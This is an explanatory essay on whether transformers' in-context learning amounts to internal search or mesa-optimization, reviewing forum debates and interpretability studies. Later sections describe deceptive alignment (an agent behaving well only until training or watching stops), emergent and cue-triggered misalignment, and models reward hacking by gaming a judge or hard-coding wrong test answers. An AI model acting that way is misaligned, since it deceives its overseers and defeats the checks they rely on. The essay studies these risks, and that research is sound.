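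Demski places gradient descent on the selection side, although its feedback is often imperfect. By this standard, a regression transformer that takes gradient steps performs selection, because the poor prediction after its first layer has no consequences and only the last layer's answer matters. DeepMind's bandit player is a controller, since it receives each payout, good or bad. In a 2020 post, he applied the distinction to trained networks, which could contain an inner searcher or an inner controller. He acknowledged that the learner inside the bandit network might be more like a thermostat, adjusting its behavior by simple rules.

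A system can be both a selector and a controller, because selection describes what happens inside it and control describes its effects on the outside. Demski wondered whether he had distinguished two kinds of system or only two ways of analyzing the same one. GPT-3 gets one chance at each token it writes, so it looks like a controller from the outside, but it may still select among options internally.

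### Barnett's objection

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argued that the 2019 definition excludes even humans, who are supposed to be the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. He thought that a person making a decision usually considers at most three or four alternatives, and that the heuristics that suggest those alternatives mostly determine what the person chooses.

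Barnett also described a simple network trained to navigate a maze with keys in it. The network moves toward a key when it sees one and otherwise follows the wall. Its only selection happens at the end, when it outputs the move with the highest score, though an observer might think it was planning routes. Going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward during training, so the network could keep collecting keys in a new environment where they are worthless, without doing any search.

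He preferred to talk about malign generalization, in which a system trained to bring about one outcome brings about another so bad that we would rather it had failed completely. The regression transformer does not do this. When its inputs are much larger than those in training, its predictions are wrong, which is ordinary failure whatever we call the algorithm.

Other participants replied that people do sometimes optimize explicitly. One imagined a prisoner who reads and socializes for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. His days look much like those of a prisoner with no plans, but a guard should treat him like a prisoner who thinks only about escaping. Similarly, a language model could handle most prompts with heuristics and still search on a few, so evidence of heuristics on typical prompts cannot rule out search.

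### Whether gradient descent is search at all

In a related discussion, one participant said that even standard machine-learning algorithms do not seem like search, because a gradient gives the direction to move and the algorithm doesn't need to try alternatives. The participant still thought these algorithms fit the definition of mesa-optimization well enough, because they have a clear objective and are more than a collection of heuristics. On this view, the regression transformer is a mesa-optimizer that does not search.

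John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks of search more broadly. *Searching for Search (old)*, a set of draft notes from the AI company Conjecture, quotes his view that a general search process takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution that scores well. Listing the options and evaluating each one is a very inefficient way to do this. He also counts gradient descent as search, even though it gets almost none of its results from evaluating options directly.

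A critic answered that this would also make Gauss-Jordan elimination a search algorithm, though it solves linear equations directly, without evaluating any possibilities, as in the last row of the table above. Wentworth said that he meant to exclude methods that work on only a few problems. That probably excludes the regression transformer too, because each prompt gives it the same type of problem with new numbers, and it can minimize only the squared error of a linear fit.

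| View | Several gradient steps | Solving directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | a mesa-optimizer, if the squared error counts as explicit | not one |
| Demski | selection | not selection |
| Learning algorithms are not search | a mesa-optimizer without search | unclear |
| Wentworth | gradient descent is search, but this version is too narrow to be general | too narrow |
| Barnett | the label matters less than how the network fails | the same |

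The claim by von Oswald and colleagues that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers" is therefore correct under some of these definitions. But the worry about mesa-optimizers is largely about systems that plan, and fitting a line does not involve planning.

### Maxwell's argument that prediction rewards lookahead

In 2020, John Maxwell argued that training on text could produce a more familiar kind of search, in which the network considers how a text might continue before it predicts the next word. His example was a poem about cheeses, in which "orange" seems the most likely next word. Very few words rhyme with "orange," so a program that always picks the most likely word would soon be stuck for a rhyme.

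Beam search is a standard way around this problem. It keeps a fixed number of partial continuations, extends each one by a word, multiplies the word probabilities together, and discards all but the most likely. The search normally runs outside the language model. Maxwell imagined running beam search with GPT, noting the first word of each surviving continuation, and averaging the result with GPT's own prediction.

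For example, suppose GPT alone gives "marigold" a probability of 0.1, and 40% of the surviving continuations begin with it. Averaging the two equally gives 0.25. If the poem does continue with "marigold," the loss falls from 2.3 to 1.4. Gradient descent favors whatever lowers the loss, so Maxwell expected it to push GPT toward doing something like beam search internally.

Maxwell thought a transformer could run a beam search because it needs fewer sequential steps than most optimization algorithms, although the number of layers would limit how far ahead the transformer could look. A network that had learned to look ahead in poems might use the same ability elsewhere, for instance on chess problems in its training text. But he also admitted that it might be easier for GPT to learn which words are hard to rhyme than to look ahead.

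### What an ideal predictor would gain

David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected that GPT-3 never trains on its own output and learns only to match the probability of the next token given the text so far. That probability already takes every possible future into account:

P(next | text) = Σ over futures P(next, future | text)

Krueger argued that if poets avoid "orange" because it is hard to rhyme, its correct probability is already low, so an ideal predictor gains nothing by looking ahead. Maxwell replied that an ideal predictor gains nothing from any change. He was asking what training would reward in a predictor that still makes mistakes. Krueger had already allowed that estimating the right probability efficiently might sometimes require approximating beam search. Krueger's argument therefore establishes the best prediction, but not how a network would calculate it.

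The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had a more practical objection. He compared text to weather, which becomes unpredictable after a few days even for an excellent forecaster. Writers want to tell readers things the readers could not have guessed, and the model isn't told who the writer is. If a model has an independent 50% chance of predicting each token correctly, it gets eight in a row right only once in 256 attempts. The continuations it explores will nearly always differ from what the author wrote, so a built-in beam search would take up many parameters for little benefit.

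Later evidence supports him on ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three language models to predict the tokens the models were about to write. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were not clearly better than guessing from word frequencies. Maxwell replied that lookahead is worth learning even if it improves prediction only slightly. This is more plausible for poems and chess games, where later text has to satisfy strict constraints, than for most web text.

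### Planning to say "an"

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued that GPT must look ahead very often, because even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. He thought the network does this using concepts that cover many tokens, such as the cadence of a sentence or the idea it expresses, and does not need beam search. Maxwell called these learned heuristics and found them less worrying, since a network could not easily reuse them to plan in an unfamiliar domain.

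Choosing between "a" and "an" requires little search. Suppose a sentence about someone who handles financial records will end with "accountant" with probability 0.6, "auditor" with probability 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3. The probability of "an" is then 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The network can add these probabilities without choosing a noun or comparing what would follow from each article.

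In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for a planning mechanism in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). A model that already represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" is probably not planning backward, because it would write "is" next in any case.

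Given the start of a sentence like the one about financial records, only the model with 14 billion parameters reliably produced "an" when it was needed. The smallest models always chose "a." Hanna and Ameisen then broke the models' activations down into features, each of which tends to represent one concept, and found features for the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. They had much less effect when the researchers froze the network's other features, so they worked largely through intermediate steps.

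The larger models also handled sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there," where the model has to work out that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are." Treating a common phrase as a single word, as a model might do with "an accountant," would not explain this. Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog."

These results are good evidence for the kind of planning Byrnes described, because an internal representation of a later word influences an earlier one. The experiment does not show whether the network first compares several nouns and picks the best, as the 2019 definition would require.

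### Planned rhymes

Writing rhyming couplets requires longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen report that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers intervened on the planned word, the model changed the rest of the line to fit.

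Other models seem to do less of this. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines, and the larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time. They often represented the rhyme in advance but seldom prepared for it in the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues seem more optimistic in *What's the plan?* (2026), which covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they steered each model toward a different ending by adding a vector to its activations, the words before the ending changed too.

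The two findings are compatible because a model can write toward an ending that researchers supply even if it doesn't usually select one itself. Hanna and Ameisen also elicited some planning from Qwen-3 in ordinary prose by steering it toward a chosen word.

Ma and Rui tested whether models use the information that a probe can find. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and looked at the activations at the line break, just before the model starts the second line. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a linear probe predicted the final rhyming word much better from these activations than from those at the next few tokens.

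They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model had stored its plan there, the second line should switch to the new rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B it switched in up to 63% of samples, though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never switched, although replacing the activations at the first line's last word did change the rhyme. Those two models apparently take the rhyme from "fright" and make little use of the information the probe found at the line break.

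Probes alone would have suggested that all three models store a plan at the line break. Even in Gemma, the stored information could be just the required rhyme sound, or a single word that the network associates strongly with that sound. A planned rhyme would be the result of search only if the network had compared it with other possible endings.

### Mazes and chess

Some researchers have looked for search in small networks trained on tasks where it should be useful. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to find the shortest path through a maze. It is hard to tell early in a maze whether a route leads to the exit, so a network that explores several routes has an advantage.

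Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, could reconstruct an entire maze from a transformer's activations at a single token. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, altered individual features of these internal maps and confirmed that the networks use them, though activating a feature was easier than suppressing one. Neither result establishes search, because a network would need such a map whether it searched for a path or picked its direction by a learned rule.

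Chess may be a better example. Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found mechanistic evidence of learned lookahead in a chess-playing network. The value of a chess move depends on the replies to it, so training on chess rewards lookahead much more consistently than training on web text does.

### Finding a maximum without writing anything down

A simpler test is to ask a language model to score several options and pick the best. Alex Mallen tried this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each option was a position and a short list of digits, and its value was the digit at that position, counting from zero. In this example the right answer is C:

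| Option | Position | Digits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

Both models did best when they could explain their reasoning before answering. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-4 had some success, but only if the instructions came before the list, so that it could work out each value as it read the option. With the instructions at the end, both models had to do everything in the last few tokens, and neither could. Mallen also tried adding filler text to give the models more room.

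This was a one-day experiment with almost no prompt tuning, and both models are now old. The models also had trouble computing even a single value when the instructions came last, so the failure may have had little to do with comparing options. Still, there is a structural reason to expect some difficulty. A transformer's layers do not share weights, so it would need ten copies of the scoring circuit to score ten options at once at a single token. If each option has its own place in the text, the same circuit can process all of them in parallel.

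By the same reasoning, each solved example in a few-shot prompt has its own tokens, so a transformer can easily perform the same calculation on every example, as the gradient-descent construction requires. The possible rules behind the examples do not appear in the text, so a network that tried out ten rules would have to store them in its activations. This makes searching over rules seem less natural for a transformer than adjusting a single fit.

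### Search written out as text

A model that writes out its reasoning avoids much of this difficulty. It can propose an answer, check it, reject it and try another. Each attempt becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the process can take many more steps than the network has layers. The options and the criterion for choosing among them are in the text, so the model and its text together can meet the 2019 definition even if no single forward pass does.

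OpenAI's o-series and later reasoning models work in roughly this way. In a discussion of the o-series, one researcher warned that getting better results from longer thinking is very different from having an explicit internal goal that could be replaced with another. The written reasoning may also omit some of what influenced the answer. But a search written out in text is easier to examine than one in the activations.

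In the few-shot tests of 2020, GPT-3 usually had to answer immediately after the question, often in one or a few tokens. Any search would have had to happen within the forward passes that produced the answer, so the success of later reasoning models is not evidence that GPT-3 searched.

### What internal search would look like

Regression is a poor task for finding search in a network. The squared error of a linear fit has a single minimum, and the gradient leads toward it from any starting point, so a network doesn't need to explore alternatives. "Searching for Search (old)" makes this point about climbing a hill with one peak, and contrasts it with reversing a cryptographic hash, where a failed guess gives no information about what to guess next. The notes also propose that if a network is considering a possible future, a causal chain should run from the activations that represent that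 future to the network's action.

A few-shot prompt with several plausible rules would be a better test. The example (2, 4) fits doubling, adding two and squaring, which give 10, 7 and 25 for the input 5. A second example, (3, 6), leaves only doubling. If the network searches, researchers should be able to find all three rules in its activations, each with a score, and the scores for adding two and squaring should drop after the second example. Artificially raising either score should then change the answer, to 7 for adding two or 25 for squaring.

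A network that fits a line by gradient descent would have no such scores to alter, and changing one of its errors would shift its answer gradually. A network that averages over rules, as in the Bayesian account, would have something like scores, but raising one slightly would shift the probabilities of the answers in proportion. A network that selects one rule should switch its answer when a new rule has the highest score.

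The network might still have memorized how to choose among a few familiar rules. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test with rules absent from training, and then asking for the rule that fits the examples worst. If the same circuit scored the unfamiliar rules and now chose the one with the lowest score, it would be performing search even by Wentworth's standard.

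## Whether learning in context implies goals

If in-context learning were optimization, its objective would be whatever the network improves as it processes the examples. In the regression transformer that von Oswald and colleagues studied, this is the squared error on the solved examples in the prompt. The rule the network fits exists only in its activations, so it is lost when the prompt is gone. Reducing this error is a harmless objective and has little in common with the ones that made people worry about mesa-optimizers.

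### What the 2019 argument needs

Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives extend to the real world. Their argument depends on four conditions, though they do not list them this way. The objective must persist from one prompt to the next, concern outcomes beyond the next token, be able to differ from the training objective, and guide the network's choice of outputs.

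| Condition | Regression transformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Persists across prompts | shown for the error formula, refuted for the fitted rule | refuted for anything learned from a prompt, unknown for an objective in the weights |
| Concerns outcomes beyond the next token | refuted | unknown |
| Can differ from the training objective | shown, but harmless | unknown |
| Guides the choice of outputs | shown for a single layer | unknown |

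The regression transformer's weights encode the formula for the error, so the network applies the same criterion to every prompt. But nothing in its calculation depends on how well it will do on later prompts. Similarly, a chess program plays to win every game, but it will not lose one game to win the next two.

Hubinger and colleagues use an example to explain why a longer-term objective matters. Training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible in five attempts. Training can modify the agent after the first and second attempts, but not after later ones. If the agent heads for B on its first attempt, training corrects it, and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. They call this second strategy deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that covers later attempts,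 some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the modifications will stop. An agent whose objective covered only the current attempt would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

The regression transformer receives only lists of numbers and meets none of these requirements. GPT-3 may have had some of the relevant knowledge, because its training text probably included descriptions of how people train language models, but that knowledge would not give it an objective to protect.

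On the second condition, the regression transformer's error is measured on labels already in the prompt and does not depend on anything that happens after the model answers. GPT-3's training also scored its predictions one token at a time, but this does not settle what the trained network represents. Later models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plan a rhyme several words ahead, though a rhyme is still an outcome within the text rather than an objective about the reader or the world. Demski conceded in 2021 that a question-answering system with no concern for later effects would not be steering the world in a bad direction, even if it was misaligned.

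The third condition holds in the regression transformer because training minimizes the error on the question, while the network minimizes the error on the examples. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), but the correct answer for 3 is 9 because the rule has changed. With a suitable step size, the network fits both examples perfectly and answers 6, which meets its own objective but not the one it was trained for. However, any method with the same information would make this mistake, and the only consequence is a wrong number.

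Training a text predictor tends to remove differences between its learned objective and the training objective wherever they affect predictions. If pursuing some other objective lowered the probability of the correct word from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss on that word would rise from 0.11 to 0.69, and gradient descent would adjust the weights to reduce it. A different objective could survive if it led to the same predictions on nearly all the training text, as in the 2019 maze example where every door was red.

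On the fourth condition, the match between trained and constructed weights shows that the error calculation produces the single-layer network's answer. Nobody has found an objective in GPT-3 whose effect on its outputs could be tested. Not knowing whether GPT-3 meets the four conditions does not mean there is an even chance that it has a mesa-objective. Hubinger guessed on AXRP in 2021 that most systems of the time lacked this kind of internal structure, but stressed that nobody could look inside them well enough to check.

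### From flexible learning to an unintended goal

Demski argued in 2020 that a system that learns on the fly is less constrained by its training data, and so could capably pursue a goal that nobody intended. He based this on the intuition that we can expect a system to behave predictably between cases it was trained on, but not far outside them. This case for concern does not require GPT-3 to resemble the regression transformer.

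Even four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, which allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different rules for labeling each set "accept" or "reject." If a network can only choose among 50 stored rules, its developers can test them all, but if it can learn any rule from examples, they can test only a fraction of what it might do.

This supports the claim that a learner is harder to test, but it does not show that the learner has a goal. In each of the 65,536 cases, the network follows the rule in its prompt and has no preference among the rules. An unintended goal would have to come from the content of a particular prompt or from the weights.

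Hubinger's distinction between robust capabilities and robust objectives explains how a goal in the weights could combine with learning in context. The maze agent that pursues red things instead of doors has a capability that generalizes, but its objective does not. If it could also learn the layout of an unfamiliar maze while moving through it, it would reach red things more reliably, but this learning would not correct its preference for them.

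Learning in context could make a bad objective more dangerous, but it isn't evidence that a model has one. In 2021 Hubinger thought that models did not yet pursue the wrong objective competently in unfamiliar situations, since they mostly just performed badly there. This is less reassuring about today's models, which are much more capable.

### Demski's later argument about hidden abilities

In a 2021 post on degrees of misalignment, Demski argued that researchers should look beyond explicit search. A network might steer competently toward the wrong outcome using learned rules, or it might have information it doesn't reveal. He thought GPT-3 was "almost certainly" hiding its intelligence in small ways. For example, if the prompt contains spelling mistakes, GPT-3 adds more, although it can spell.

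A reader replied that these don't count as mistakes in the model's task, which is to predict the text, because a bad speller will probably go on spelling badly. Demski agreed that the behavior followed from the training objective. He also wrote that hidden information doesn't imply inner optimization, since an image classifier has more information about its images than its labels reveal. He said he had no idea whether GPT-3 searched internally.

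Demski proposed an experiment in which researchers would train one model to predict which answers get upvotes on question-and-answer websites, then use it to fine-tune GPT-3 toward intelligent and helpful answers. If GPT-3 improved only slightly, it had little ability that its earlier answers hadn't shown. If its answers became better than any in the training data, he would take this as significant evidence of "a kind of inner optimizer."

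AI companies have since made language models far more helpful by fine-tuning them on human ratings, which is close to what he proposed. This hardly seems to be evidence of a hidden objective, because a text predictor can imitate both careless and expert writers, and fine-tuning may just make it imitate the experts more often. The experiment measures how much ability the original prompts failed to bring out, not how strongly the model pursues any goal.

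The same post contains an argument that does not depend on prompts. For any set of training tasks, someone could devise a second set that would train the same behavior on those tasks and harmful behavior elsewhere. Some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis hold that training mostly selects among smaller networks already present in the random starting weights. If so, the harmful network would be there from the start, and training on the original tasks would not select against it. Demski at first considered this conclusion silly but became less sure. One commenter answered that harmless networks might outnumber the harmful one, and that the second set of tasks might create the harmful behavior rather than select it. Both replies seem reasonable, and the argument shows at most that a network can behave well in training and still have a bad objective.

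### Learning without a goal

The best reply to Demski is that a system can learn rules from examples whatever its goal, or without having one. A spreadsheet can fit a line to past prices. An investor may use the line to make money and a regulator to detect fraud, but the spreadsheet has neither aim. If GPT-3 fits a rule to its prompt, it may be doing the same kind of thing with a much wider range of rules.

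Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the objective that a system's behavior appears to serve, and they note that even a brick has one in a trivial sense. Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It behaved as if it were trying to win, but he guessed that it consisted largely of heuristics that training had selected because they led to wins. Similarly, when a few-shot prompt contains additions, GPT-3 behaves as if it were trying to add correctly. We can call this a behavioral objective, but it changes with the examples and gives us no reason to think there is a fixed objective behind it.

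Even evidence that GPT-3 searches internally would not settle whether it has goals. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that they assume search gives a system enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A network might search for the rule behind a set of examples without having any further objective.

They also suggested that predicting text could lead to goals more directly, because predicting what people do might require a process similar to human judgment, "complete with internal motives." GPT-3 learned from human writing, so this possibility fits it better than the comparison with regression does. But the motives would be those of the writer it was predicting, and they would change from one document to the next unless something else made one set permanent.

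Popular accounts of mesa-optimizers did not necessarily rely on few-shot learning either. Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explained the idea with human evolution and an imaginary strawberry-picking robot. The robot is trained in daylight to put strawberries in a shiny metal bucket, but it actually learns to throw them at bright objects. If it has only reflexes, it will aim at a streetlight when its developers test it at night, and they will correct it. If it is a clever planner, it may use the bucket until they stop watching.

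Alexander wrote that there were no known full mesa-optimizers. His closest example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose objective of winning was hard-coded. He expected mesa-optimizers because planning is useful in many situations, so gradient descent should eventually find it. He did not mention GPT-3 or few-shot learning, and his argument does not depend on GPT-3's ability to learn from a prompt.

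### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

Later experiments tested more directly whether a prompt can give a model an unwanted aim. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples of bad behavior in a prompt can lead to misaligned answers on unrelated topics. Other researchers had already seen this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning. A model they had trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Afonin and colleagues attributed the effect of prompts to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that the effect grew when instructions prioritized the context.

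Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, investigated what about the prompt causes this. They presented eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports either as examples of an assistant's answers or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 questions, many on other topics. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

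Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when given the documents. With the examples, which contained the same advice, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 higher for sports. The difference remained when the researchers removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. In one case, the model answered a question about loneliness after moving abroad by recommending cutting off all social support.

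An instruction to continue the style of the text had an even larger effect, as these results for the finance advice show:

| Form of the advice | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0% | 68.0% |

The same instruction had no effect when the text contained safe advice. For xAI's Grok 4.1, the gap between examples and documents was 10.9 points on finance, but Liu and colleagues found no gap for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The gap is therefore not a general consequence of learning in context.

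These results look more like recalled behavior than a newly formed goal. Investment tips contain no information about how to advise a lonely person, so the model must have drawn on some existing idea of how a reckless adviser talks. The effect in Gemini was strongest with only two to eight finance examples, and a plain description of the behavior could replace the examples. Reynolds and McDonell had found something similar in translation, where a good description worked about as well as solved examples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain their results, since a model that continues harmful behavior on request will give harmful answers.

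A system message could also prevent the effect. Two prompts designed to make Gemini continue the bad behavior produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message described the text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to zero in all four tests. But the message was present while the model processed the text, so the experiment does not show whether an instruction could undo the behavior after it had started.

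### What fine-tuning adds

Unlike examples in a prompt, fine-tuning can create a tendency that persists across prompts, but that tendency need not be a general goal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They could use the original model's activations to predict which prompts would get the most harmful answers. The closer a prompt was to the center of the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 settings.

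We would expect a coherent harmful goal to affect answers wherever it was relevant, not mainly where the prompt resembled the training data. The method has some weaknesses. The main results use the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern, and the AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also found that switching the format of the training data between advice and code, while keeping the content the same, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

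Models that were only prompted to act as an evil persona showed no such relation with distance. Prompting and fine-tuning therefore seem to spread bad behavior in different ways, so results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that a model may pass ordinary evaluations but still misbehave when a question contains cues from its harmful training. This can happen when developers mix the harmful training data with harmless data, fine-tune on harmless data afterwards, or add a prompt during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable. The cues trigger a tendency that was already in the weights, but an experimenter who did not know the model's history could easily mistake it for a goal that the model had formed in context.

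### Chasing a score in the prompt

In reward hacking, a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. This usually happens during training, but feedback in the prompt can produce it while the weights stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model repeatedly revised its writing to raise its score from a second model acting as judge. The judge's scores could keep rising while quality, as people would rate it, stayed the same or fell. GPT-4 reward hacked less than GPT-3.5. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that in-context reinforcement learning can also make honest models reward hack.

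Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, asked models to write programs and gave them results from tests, some of which had wrong expected answers. In one example, a model's first program passed every correct test, but after feedback from a wrong test, the model changed the program to satisfy it, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models sometimes gave up correct programs in this way, for instance by hard-coding the wrong answer. Training on examples with misleading feedback made two smaller models more resistant to it.

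Of these experiments, the ones on reward hacking come closest to optimization in the 2019 sense, because the model produces a candidate, receives a score and tries again. But the criterion is in the judge or the tests, and the model stops pursuing it when the feedback stops. The programming results could also reflect a mistake about the evidence rather than a new goal, as when a programmer who trusts the tests changes a correct program because one fails. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling the model which tests are wrong. If it still passed those tests at the expense of the hidden ones, it would be pursuing the score.

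An aim can also persist through text. If a program copies earlier answers into each new prompt, as many AI agents do, any bad examples among them continue to influence later answers. Deleting the text would end that influence, so deletion is a simple way to distinguish such an aim from an objective in the weights.

### How researchers could detect a persistent objective

To show that a model can form a goal in context, researchers would need a goal that it could not recall from training. They could invent a quantity, give examples of choices that increase it, and then present a situation in which only a very different kind of choice would increase it. A model that had only copied the style of the examples would repeat the old choices. Making the new choice would show that the model can infer and pursue a new goal, although the goal would last only as long as the prompt.

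A persistent mesa-objective has to be in the weights, so researchers should look for it by giving the model prompts without examples. They would first need to find an internal representation of some outcome that influences the model's outputs on unrelated tasks, such as stories, programs and advice. Finding a representation with the right label would not be enough. The host of AXRP described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility," set to the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer" that minimized it, so anyone who relied on the names would wrongly conclude that the program selected long paths.

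Researchers would therefore have to change the representation and observe how the model behaves. If it is an objective, replacing the outcome it represents with another should redirect the model's behavior on all these tasks without reducing its skill. When the usual way to reach the outcome is blocked, the model should find another way. It should also sometimes choose a less probable continuation because that continuation leads to the outcome, which pure prediction would not explain. And the objective should keep influencing the model's choices when the examples in its prompt favor a different outcome.
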